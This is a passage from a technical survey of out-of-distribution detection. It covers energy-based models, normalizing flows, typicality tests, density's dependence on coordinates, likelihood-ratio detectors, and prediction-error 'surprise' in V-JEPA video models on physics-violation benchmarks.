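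JEM does not improve calibration on every dataset. In Elflein's thesis, it reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 5.7 to 2.6 percentage points, though its accuracy was about four points lower than the plain classifier's. It also reduced the error on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing) and Segment (tabular measurements from patches of outdoor photographs). On Sensorless (tabular measurements from electric motors), the error rose from 0.45 to 7.2 points. These figures describe label probabilities on familiar data. They don't show that the model assigns correct probabilities to images, or that its confidence is right on unfamiliar data.

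Grathwohl and colleagues compared JEM with Glow, a normalizing flow, on out-of-distribution detection. Flows are density models made of invertible steps, so they can compute the probability density exactly. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and "confidence" is the maximum softmax probability.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Interpolated CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
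| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| JEM, energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| JEM, steepness of the energy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Plain classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

JEM's energy detects unfamiliar inputs much better than the flow's density, but worse than a plain classifier's confidence on every dataset except faces. JEM's own confidence does better than its energy on all four datasets. On uniform noise, however, the energy separates the inputs perfectly, while JEM's confidence has an AUROC of 0.41. The steepness score measures how fast the energy changes around an image, and its success is an early sign that low density alone does not identify unfamiliar inputs.

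JEM's energy may depend partly on an image's class and background, judging by samples drawn from the model. The 100 samples with the lowest energies were all cars. Within a class, the lowest-energy samples all had a centered object on a white background, while higher-energy samples had colorful backgrounds such as forests. An unfamiliar object on a plain background might therefore get a low energy too.

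Some recent models are called energy-based but are not trained this way. Ramos, Hammad and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Energy-Based Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware Collider Data Analyses*, define an event's energy for each of two classes as the squared distance between its embedding and a learned point for that class. They normalize only over the two labels, so they need no sampling, and they flag an event when the lower of its two energies exceeds a threshold. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two energies. Moving an embedding at right angles to the line between the class points changes both energies equally and leaves the loss the same, so the offset described in the previous section remains.

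### Where plain energy models do well

Elflein and colleagues tested whether energy models trained without labels detect unfamiliar inputs better than other methods. They trained networks with contrastive divergence, sliced score matching and VERA, which replaces the Langevin chains with a second network that learns to generate samples. They compared these with normalizing flows and the energy score of an ordinary classifier. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, guessing gives 50 and a completely reversed ranking gives about 31.

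| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Classifier energy | Flow | Contrastive divergence | Score matching | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 63 | 58 | 51 | 54 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 48 | 32 | 61 | 46 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 39 | 50 | 76 | 49 | 46 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 83 | 49 | 32 | 68 | 68 |
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 69 | 62 | 51 | 59 | 78 |
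| Segment | Class left out | 33 | 99 | 98 | 79 | 95 |
| Sensorless | Classes left out | 33 | 94 | 73 | 67 | 46 |

Contrastive divergence did best on house numbers and textures, but its scores there had standard deviations of 25 and 17 points between runs. It almost always ranked handwritten digits as more familiar than the familiar images. The flows did best on both tabular datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, every method averaged between 52 and 57 across the five sets of unfamiliar images, barely better than guessing. Across all tests, including artificial inputs such as noise, contrastive divergence scored 11.9% higher than the flows, VERA 4.3% higher and score matching 4.3% lower.

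These numbers may also make the models look somewhat better than they are. Elflein and colleagues selected a version of each model by its performance on a sample of unfamiliar data, and for CIFAR-10 that sample came from two of the datasets used in the test.

The energies may depend mostly on simple local patterns that all natural images share. One test of this idea used images of random noise smoothed to different degrees. Energy models trained without labels on images of clothing gave lower energies to smoother noise, while the energies from a model trained with labels did not change with the smoothing.

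### Labels, embeddings and bottlenecks

Labels might help if the energies miss what an image shows. When Elflein and colleagues added a classification loss, as in JEM, detection of natural unfamiliar data improved by about 30% on average. Most of the gain came from the clothing pictures and the motor measurements. With contrastive divergence, the score for digits against clothing rose from 32 to 83, but on CIFAR-10 the average result worsened by 11%. Detection of artificial inputs fell by about 12% overall. A heavier classification loss made the energy fall as inputs moved away from the training data, whereas a detector needs it to rise.

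JEM's results also depend heavily on the setup. In the workshop paper, a classifier trained with contrastive divergence scored 94 at telling Japanese characters from clothing. In Elflein's thesis, which used a larger network, JEM scored 49 on the same task, and a plain classifier's confidence scored 98.

Training the energy model on embeddings from an already trained classifier, instead of on pixels, helped more. With contrastive divergence, it raised the average score over the five sets of images unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 model from 57 to 84. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that an energy model trained only on a classifier's embeddings of familiar images matches or beats strong detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

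However, a model trained on embeddings can miss gross errors in its inputs. Elflein and colleagues also tested the models on house-number images with pixel values from 0 to 255, without the usual rescaling. A mistake in the software that prepares a camera's images could produce similar inputs. The CIFAR-10 model trained on embeddings with contrastive divergence scored 31, so it ranked practically all of these faulty images as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images. The version trained on pixels scored 58, and a flow detected the faulty images perfectly.

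Changing the architecture improved detection even without labels. Elflein and colleagues inserted bottlenecks that compress the features after each block of the network to a fifth of their size. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, detection of unfamiliar natural images improved by 15% to 20% for all three training methods. They attribute the improvement to compression removing redundant local detail.

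In a thesis, Elflein also tried to get both kinds of uncertainty from one energy. The thesis's Energy-Prior Network treats exp(−E(x)) as the amount of evidence behind a classification. On artificial data with three overlapping clusters, the network gave high aleatoric uncertainty in the overlaps and high epistemic uncertainty away from the data. On images it was badly underconfident. One version classified 92% of the clothing pictures correctly but had a calibration error of 76 points. Elflein attributes the underconfidence to the partition function, which training does not constrain, so the amount of evidence has no fixed scale.

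### A transformer energy model for ImageNet

Energy models of this kind long worked mainly on small images. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained one on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. An existing autoencoder first compresses each image from 196,608 values to 4,096. A transformer with 609 million parameters then processes the compressed image, and the model sums energies computed at several depths of the network. Training uses 40 Langevin steps and a buffer, much as JEM does. Because the contrastive loss depends only on energy differences, the energies would otherwise drift up or down together, so Lee and colleagues penalize their squares.

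The cost is no longer prohibitive. Training took about six days on four GPUs, and by the paper's count less than a quarter of the computation behind DiT, a diffusion model of similar size. (Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.)

Lee and colleagues tested whether the energy separates ImageNet photographs from four other collections. They compared it with DiT and with SiT, a related model. Neither produces an energy, so they scored each image by the model's error in predicting the noise added to it, or a related quantity. The AUROCs were:

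| Unfamiliar images | Energy model | DiT | SiT | SiT with DINOv2 alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.636 | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.481 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.549 |

The energy model has the best average, but its results are weak on everything except wildlife. The comparison also omits ordinary classifiers. Even the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.823 in Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet tests, although the unfamiliar images in the two comparisons only partly overlapped.

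Part of the energy model's advantage may come from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, because Lee and colleagues train the energy model's internal features to resemble DINOv2's. They check this using SiT with the same kind of alignment (last column of the table), which detects unfamiliar images no better than SiT without it. They conclude that alignment alone does not explain the gap.

That check is indirect because the energy is computed directly from features shaped by the alignment, whereas the SiT score is an error in predicting noise or a similar quantity and may make little use of those features. Elflein and colleagues' success with classifier embeddings also suggests that features taken from another model can matter a great deal to an energy. A direct test would measure detection with an energy model trained without alignment. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model that way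 but compared only the quality of its generated images, which was much worse. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.717 comes from DINOv2.

### Energies for predicted transitions

An energy can also score a transition from one state to the next. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an energy E(s, a, s′) for a state s, an action a and a next state s′. They aim to learn a controller from recorded data alone. The controller is trained in simulated episodes, so it may learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

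The training loss compares the recorded next state with 20 false ones and is low when the recorded state has much lower energy than the rest. Because random false states would be too easy to reject, Fang and colleagues compress the real next state into a short code, add noise to the code, run Langevin dynamics and decode the result. This produces false states that look plausible. In a simulated episode, Langevin steps find a next state with low energy. If even this state's energy is above a threshold, the episode ends.

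On data from a simulated running robot, the energy had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual prediction error, so a linear fit to the energy would account for about 62% of the variation in the error. But the test set mixed ordinary samples with samples deliberately corrupted with noise. The corrupted samples tend to have both higher energies and larger errors, and this difference alone produces some correlation. A stricter test would measure the correlation among the ordinary samples and use natural changes instead of added noise.

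In theory, the energies may also not be comparable across different states and actions, as the threshold requires. The loss only compares next states for the same state and action, so, like a classifier's loss, it leaves an offset free, here one for each state and action. The correlation suggests that these offsets did little harm on this dataset, but the loss doesn't guarantee this on other datasets. Fang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each task, choosing values from −10 to 5.

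Their controllers scored 80.8 on average over twelve tasks, against 80.0 for the best earlier method. On the three tasks where they removed components one at a time, ending episodes at high energy added 3 to 14 points. Penalizing disagreement among five separately trained energy models added 22 to 38, so the ensemble provided most of the protection.

Energy-Based Transformers, introduced in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), learn their energies without false examples. In the method Lee and colleagues describe, the model improves a prediction by descending the energy for several steps, and training adjusts the weights through all of those steps to reduce the error of the final prediction. This loss depends only on the slope of the energy with respect to the prediction, so it too stays the same if a constant is added to every energy in a given context. It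 also does not require energies to be higher where the model predicts badly. Anyone who wants to use the energy to warn of bad predictions therefore has to check it against the trained model's errors, as Fang and colleagues did for their model.

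## Why low probability density does not identify unfamiliar inputs

Knowing the partition function Z, which the energy models in the previous section can't compute, would not improve their uneven detection results. Even a model with exactly the right density for the training data can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to the training data.

### What knowing Z would change

By the Gibbs formula, the log-density of an input x is −E(x) − log Z. Z is the same for every input, so omitting log Z shifts all the scores equally and leaves their order, the AUROC and the FPR95 unchanged. A threshold set on held-out data shifts by the same amount, so the detector flags the same inputs.

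Knowing the normalizing constant Z helps little. Normalizing flows compute density exactly, but Glow, the flow that Grathwohl and colleagues compared with JEM, assigned higher density to nearly all images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on.

### House numbers with a higher density than the training data

The idea of rejecting inputs with low density is much older than these models. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace it to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, who detected one unfamiliar class in data with 16 features.

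Generative models can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the negative log-density in bits per pixel value, where lower means more probable. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values of an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2^3300 in density. Under a model trained on pictures of clothing, handwritten digits averaged 1.833 bits and clothing averaged 2.958. The same reversal appeared in PixelCNNs, which predict an image one pixel at a time, and in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate images from a compressed code. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented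 it.

A decomposition that *Resultant* (2024) describes makes the result less mysterious. If images come from a source q and the model has density p, then

average of −log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the source is, and the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits it. A source of simple images has low entropy, so its average negative log-likelihood can be lower than that of the training data even if the model fits it worse. The measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues are consistent with this. House numbers take few bits to encode under either of two models: a Glow trained on them uses 2.057 bits per value, only 0.33 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model uses for the same images.

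Some of what the CIFAR-10 model learned also applies to images it should flag as unfamiliar. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that flows learn local correlations between pixels that are not specific to their training images. For example, neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors in photographs of both frogs and house numbers.

### Density and typicality

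The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a higher density than photographs, yet it never generates anything resembling a house number. High-dimensional Gaussians also almost never produce samples near their point of highest density. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the energy can be written as half the squared distance from the origin, so the origin has an energy of 0 and the highest density. But samples have an average squared distance of 1,000, so they lie near radius 31.6, nearly all of them between 29 and 34. Their energy is about 500, which makes their density lower than the origin's by a factor of about exp(500).

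Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows with the 999th power of its radius. Doubling the radius from 15.8 to 31.6 lowers the density by a factor of about 10^163 but raises the shell's volume by a factor of about 10^301.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. An input is typical if its negative log-density is close to the average, which is the entropy. In terms of energies, the test for a batch of M inputs is

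|average energy of the batch − average energy of the training data| ≤ ε

Log Z appears in both averages and cancels, so the test also works for an unnormalized energy model. Nalisnick and colleagues draw many batches from held-out familiar data and set ε so that 99% of them pass. In the Gaussian example, the origin fails the test because its energy is 500 below the average.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. It also flagged between 1% and 5% of familiar batches.

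| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, clothing | Printed letters | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The test flags house numbers as unfamiliar when given ten at once. But a medical or driving system usually has to check one input at a time, and Morningstar and colleagues note that the test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to one. The test also assumes that a batch is entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. The letters are a worse problem because their densities under the PixelCNN matched those of the clothing almost perfectly, and no batch size can fix that. The same happened with a Glow trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10.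 For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

A detector can also check whether features other than density are typical. Morningstar and colleagues combine several statistics of a generative model, estimate how common each value is in the training data, and reject inputs with uncommon values. They report better results than other detectors that use neither labels nor unfamiliar examples. However, someone has to choose the statistics. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the same Gaussian to show how much the result depends on that choice. The origin is extremely atypical in its distance from the center but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for real samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has exactly the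 typical radius, but the average of its coordinates is about 32 standard deviations too high.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection that applies even in one dimension and when the density is known exactly. A density is probability per unit of length or volume, so its value changes with the units.

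Suppose a sensor reading x is never negative and has density exp(−x). A reading of 10 has a density of about 0.00005 and looks like an anomaly. Now store the reading as u = 1 − exp(−x), which loses no information, since x can be computed back from u. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x. That rate is exp(−x), so the density of u is 1 everywhere. Storing the reading as v = (1 − exp(−2x))/2 reverses the ranking:

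| Stored value | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| u = 1 − exp(−x) | 1 | 1 |
| v = (1 − exp(−2x))/2 | 1.11 | 22,026 |

Readings above 10 have the same probability, 0.00005, in all three cases, and only their density differs. Typicality doesn't help with u, because every reading has exactly the average log-density.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can recode inputs to produce practically any density ranking. They also prove that this problem remains even when the overall distribution is fixed in advance. In two or more dimensions, one can recode a standard Gaussian so that it remains a standard Gaussian but a chosen familiar point and a chosen outlier swap densities.

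No engineer would store data in order to hide anomalies, but the usual coordinates are not neutral either. Cameras apply their own brightness curves and color processing, and nobody chooses these to make density a good alarm. In one of the paper's examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and almost all the rest are shades of black. The white pixels fill a thousandth of the color volume that the black ones do, so their densities are equal, and a density threshold accepts the white pixels, which a person would notice at once. (The paper prints the white share as 1001^−3, but its densities match only for 1/1001.)

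The argument has a gap for digital images. Because they are discrete, each possible image has a probability, and renaming the images does not change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but reply that the choice of categories is just as arbitrary. Changing the resolution or the number of color levels merges some images and separates others, which changes the probabilities.

### Is the model or the method at fault?

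In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these failures to flaws in the models. They argue that even unlimited samples from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would not be expected to include a house number. The true density of house numbers under that distribution should therefore be zero, and a perfect model would fully separate the two datasets. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also start from the difference between high density and typicality, and argue that a failed density test need not mean that the model is badly calibrated.

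Zhang and colleagues' argument is more convincing for house numbers. With slight noise, the true density of a house number would be positive but extremely small, and a correct model would still rank it last in ordinary pixel coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh's theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in all coordinates, but it does not explain this failure.

*Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (Laine and Tomlin, 2020) shows how easily such errors arise. Laine and Tomlin generated data from 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and fitted models of exactly the same form. The learned models used only about 12 of their 20 clusters, so they put density in the empty space between real ones. Nearly all real samples were typical under the learned models, but only about 40% of the samples from the learned models were typical of the real distribution.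 Maximum likelihood training does not directly penalize density where there is no data, and testing on familiar data would not reveal the error. Laine and Tomlin suggest training several models and rejecting any input that is atypical under at least one of them.

### The best detector depends on the alternative

If the unfamiliar inputs come from a known source, the best score for detecting them is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood and p_id are the densities of the unfamiliar and familiar sources. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio is therefore optimal for both AUROC and FPR95, and that it does not depend on the classifier's task.

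The ratio also does not depend on the coordinates. Suppose the sensor readings could instead come from a source with density 0.5 exp(−x/2). The ratio at x = 10 is then about 74, and recoding x as u does not change it because the recoding divides both densities by the same number. With one energy model for each source, the log-ratio is the difference between their energies plus a constant, so ranking inputs by the ratio does not require Z.

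Li and colleagues give an example in which the correct density is not the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. The likelihood ratio rises with x, so the best detector flags high values, and its AUROC is 0.92. Scoring by the true density of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side and reaches only 0.86. A model badly miscentered at −3 does better than the true density and nearly matches the best detector. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one.

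But the wrong model's success depends on which side the unfamiliar inputs come from. If their mean is −2 instead of 2, its AUROC drops to 0.08, while the true density's remains 0.86. So the true density can be a reasonable choice when we don't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect, at least in coordinates where distance from the familiar data is meaningful.

Using density alone amounts to assuming that p_ood is the same everywhere. The ratio then depends only on p_id, and Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density is the optimal detector in this case. But images drawn uniformly from all possible images look like colored static. Consistent with this, JEM's energy separated uniform noise from in-distribution images perfectly but did much worse on house numbers.

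Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score computed from the familiar density, there are unfamiliar sources that it cannot detect better than chance. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, one such source can be made by drawing a sample and moving it onto the line where all coordinates are equal, while keeping its distance from the origin the same. The new points look nothing like ordinary samples, but their densities under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution, so any test based on density, including a typicality test, has an AUROC of 0.5.

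A designer who doesn't know the alternative can make an explicit guess. Some methods divide the density by that of a model trained on randomly altered images, which cancels the background's contribution. Others use a general image compressor as the second model. For house numbers, even comparing the two Glow models would work well, since the one trained on house numbers assigns them a log density about 1,000 bits higher per image on average. Training a classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar examples estimates the same ratio, which may explain why Shah's extra "none of these" class worked so well for apple leaves. But if the guess is wrong, the detector loses its advantage.

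### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues extend this argument to detectors in general. A score computed from a classifier's outputs measures uncertainty about which known label applies, and one computed from its embeddings measures how far an input's embedding is from those of the training data. Neither score is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data, so Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified.

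Their experiments show both kinds of failure. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distances between embeddings could identify dogs. The AUROC was 0.537 because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score had an average FPR95 above 60%. Classifiers are also uncertain about some familiar images because they show several objects. Logit-based scores separated these images from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

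To find out how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with embeddings from DINOv2, a very large pretrained vision model, the classifier's AUROC on unknown ImageNet classes was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Existing detectors did considerably worse, so much of their error comes from a lack of information about which features matter.

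More training does not necessarily help. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian classifier would become certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Training with outliers improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, such as blurred photographs. Adding an "unfamiliar" class worked only if its examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. When the examples were cups and skyscrapers, the model recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines, one of its known classes.

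The criticism also applies to generative models. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the embedding space of a ResNet-50, then deliberately made the fit worse by gradually replacing the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection of unknown classes improved steadily.

They propose modeling a coarser representation that keeps the attributes that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs and ideally nothing else. Suppose half of a training set shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half shows cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model of individual breeds assigns a probability of 1/2,000 to each dog breed and 1/20 to each cat breed, so every dog looks a hundred times less familiar than any cat. For detecting other animals, a model of just the two categories is better because it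 assigns each a probability of one half.

Such a model cannot detect a new breed of dog. What counts as unfamiliar depends on the user's purpose, and Li and colleagues concede that the right representation may be difficult to specify even when the purpose is clear. They also want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this again requires an assumption about the other distribution. They are right that existing scores lack a general justification, but a score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still rank the relevant inputs well, as the energy score did on everyday photographs in Wisell and Sekeh's tests.

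### Density in a chosen representation

Several researchers have replied that density does identify unfamiliar inputs if one measures it on embeddings instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trains a diffusion model on embeddings from pretrained encoders. The model's likelihoods detect unfamiliar images about as well as the best existing methods, without labels or any settings to tune for detection. The energy models of Elflein and colleagues also improved greatly when they used a classifier's embeddings instead of pixels.

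This success is compatible with the theory, because a density threshold on embeddings treats unfamiliar inputs as if they were spread evenly over the embedding space, which is often a better guess than assuming they look like colored static. But the guess now depends on the encoder, which makes it harder to see, and it can be wrong. The same paper reports poor results with embeddings from convolutional encoders, and the ImageNet experiment of Li and colleagues, in which a worse fit gave better detection, also used convolutional embeddings. Good results with one encoder on one kind of change are therefore weak evidence that detection will work with a different encoder or a different kind of change.

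*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) deals with this by using several encoders, since some respond more to new classes and others to changes in appearance. It uses the most unusual score that an image gets from any encoder, and sets a joint threshold on held-out familiar data. Each added encoder may cover another kind of change, but it also makes the check less sensitive to the changes that the others already detected. If five encoders raised false alarms independently and the total rate had to stay at 5%, each could have a rate of only about 1%.

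## Prediction error as a sign of surprise in joint-embedding models

The density scores in the previous section rate each image separately. A JEPA trained on video also learns how scenes change, so its prediction error can rise when familiar objects behave in an unfamiliar way, such as when a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Researchers call this error surprise. Comparing surprise between two matched videos identifies the impossible one almost perfectly in simple simulated scenes, but does little better than chance in realistic ones. Early tests of surprise as an alarm have also given weak results.

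### How to compute surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured the surprise of V-JEPA, a video model developed at Meta. The computation has five steps:

1. Take a window of 16 frames, about two seconds of video, and split it into a context (for example, the first 2 frames) and a future (the other 14).
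2. Encode the context.
3. Predict the embeddings of the future frames from the encoded context.
4. Encode what actually happens in those frames, using a second encoder whose weights are a running average of the first one's. (The running average helps to prevent collapse.)
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of embeddings by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates.

If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the observed embedding is (0.3, 0.1), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The window then moves forward two frames and the computation repeats. The score for a whole video is the average or the maximum over its windows.

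V-JEPA learned to predict the embeddings of hidden blocks of a video from the rest of the video, rather than to predict the future. The surprise test uses the same predictor but treats the future as the hidden part.

### Possible and impossible videos

The usual test, violation of expectation, comes from developmental psychology. Psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and check whether the infants look longer at the impossible one. A model passes on a pair of videos if its surprise score is higher for the impossible one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

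V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which consists of filmed scenes. Networks with random weights scored close to 50% on IntPhys but 54% to 58% on several GRASP principles. They scored higher on those principles because some of the pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics, so 50% is too low a baseline there.

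Garrido and colleagues used the test videos to choose the context length that gave the best result for each principle, so the figures are the best that V-JEPA could reach with ideal settings. With one fixed context length for all principles, accuracy fell somewhat but stayed above chance.

The results also depend on which physical rule the video breaks. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP videos about support, in which an object should fall once nothing holds it up. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on videos about color changes, collisions or objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects are rare in the training videos, and that the model's frame rate may be too low to capture them.

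Later models show similar strengths and weaknesses. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports that a small version of V-JEPA 2, the successor model, scores 76.6% on IntPhys, 56.1% on GRASP and 52.4% on InfLevel, where chance is again 50%. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a JEPA for control that gives consistently higher surprise when an object in one of three simulated environments suddenly jumps to a random place. Such a jump is a large change, and these small environments contain little else that could cause surprise.

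### Why a matched pair is easier than a threshold

An alarm has to work from a single video, without an otherwise identical video of possible events for comparison. This is much harder because some scenes are more difficult to predict than others, whatever happens in them.

Suppose an impossible event adds 0.01 to the surprise score of any video. In one scene, the possible video scores 0.55 and the impossible one 0.56. In a busier scene, they score 0.58 and 0.59. Comparing the scores within each pair identifies the impossible video, because subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of the scene's difficulty. But no single threshold classifies all four videos correctly, since any threshold low enough to flag the impossible video at 0.56 also flags the possible one at 0.58.

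V-JEPA's measured scores have the same problem. For IntPhys videos in which objects vanish or appear, the average surprise of the impossible video was only 0.008 higher than that of its possible twin, while the scores of the possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.016. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a random impossible video scores higher than a random possible one about 65% of the time (an AUROC of 0.65), even though the model almost always scores the impossible video higher within a matched pair.

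Taking each video's maximum surprise works better than taking its average, which dilutes the most surprising moment with ordinary frames. By the same calculation, the AUROC rises to about 0.86 for vanishing objects and 0.71 for objects that jump from place to place. Using the maximum, V-JEPA was at least as accurate on IntPhys's private test videos as people recruited online.

But the maximum also responds to harmless events. An object that enters the scene is hard to predict and causes a spike in surprise. Garrido and colleagues reduce such spikes by computing the surprise at each starting frame with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value.

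### Realistic scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,416 videos of photorealistic simulated scenes. The impossible events all involve something hidden from view, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. The videos come in groups of four, in which an outcome that is possible in one setting is impossible in the other, so a model cannot succeed by preferring one kind of motion. For example, a ball that rolls straight on is normal on a clear path but impossible if a brick is in the way.

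The earlier V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys but 53.8% on the new main set. V-JEPA 2 scored highest among the predictive models, at 57.5%. People reached 96.4%, even though they rated each video separately, while the models had the easier task of comparing pairs. When Bordes and colleagues had the models judge single videos, accuracy was even closer to chance (50%).

Even the 57.5% is somewhat inflated, because it is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% (97 of 172 pairs) in its only run on a held-out set. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

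Bordes and colleagues consider limited memory one likely cause of the drop. Objects stay hidden longer than in the older tests, and the models can process only a few frames at once. If the last view of an object lies outside the context, the prediction error cannot rise when the object fails to reappear. Sampling frames further apart lets the context cover more time but makes motion harder to follow.

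In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results on the same test. V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, and a V-JEPA they trained on recordings from head cameras worn by three young children scored 50%. They also plotted surprise frame by frame, and the curves for the possible and the impossible video were nearly the same, even for a pair that all the V-JEPA models classified correctly. When two curves are that close, a little noise can change which has the higher average.

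### Where in the frame the error arises

A model can judge a pair of videos correctly for reasons other than the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the parts of the frame where the object differs between the possible and impossible videos. They then compared the two videos' prediction errors, both in those parts alone and over the whole frame.

Comparing error over the whole frame can give the opposite result from comparing it only in the marked region, where the violation occurs. In one pair of videos, the impossible video's error was 0.069 higher in the marked region but 0.017 lower over the whole frame, because unrelated parts of the picture reversed a correct signal. In another pair, the impossible video's error was 0.032 lower in the marked region but 0.0007 higher over the whole frame, so the usual test would count the pair as a success.

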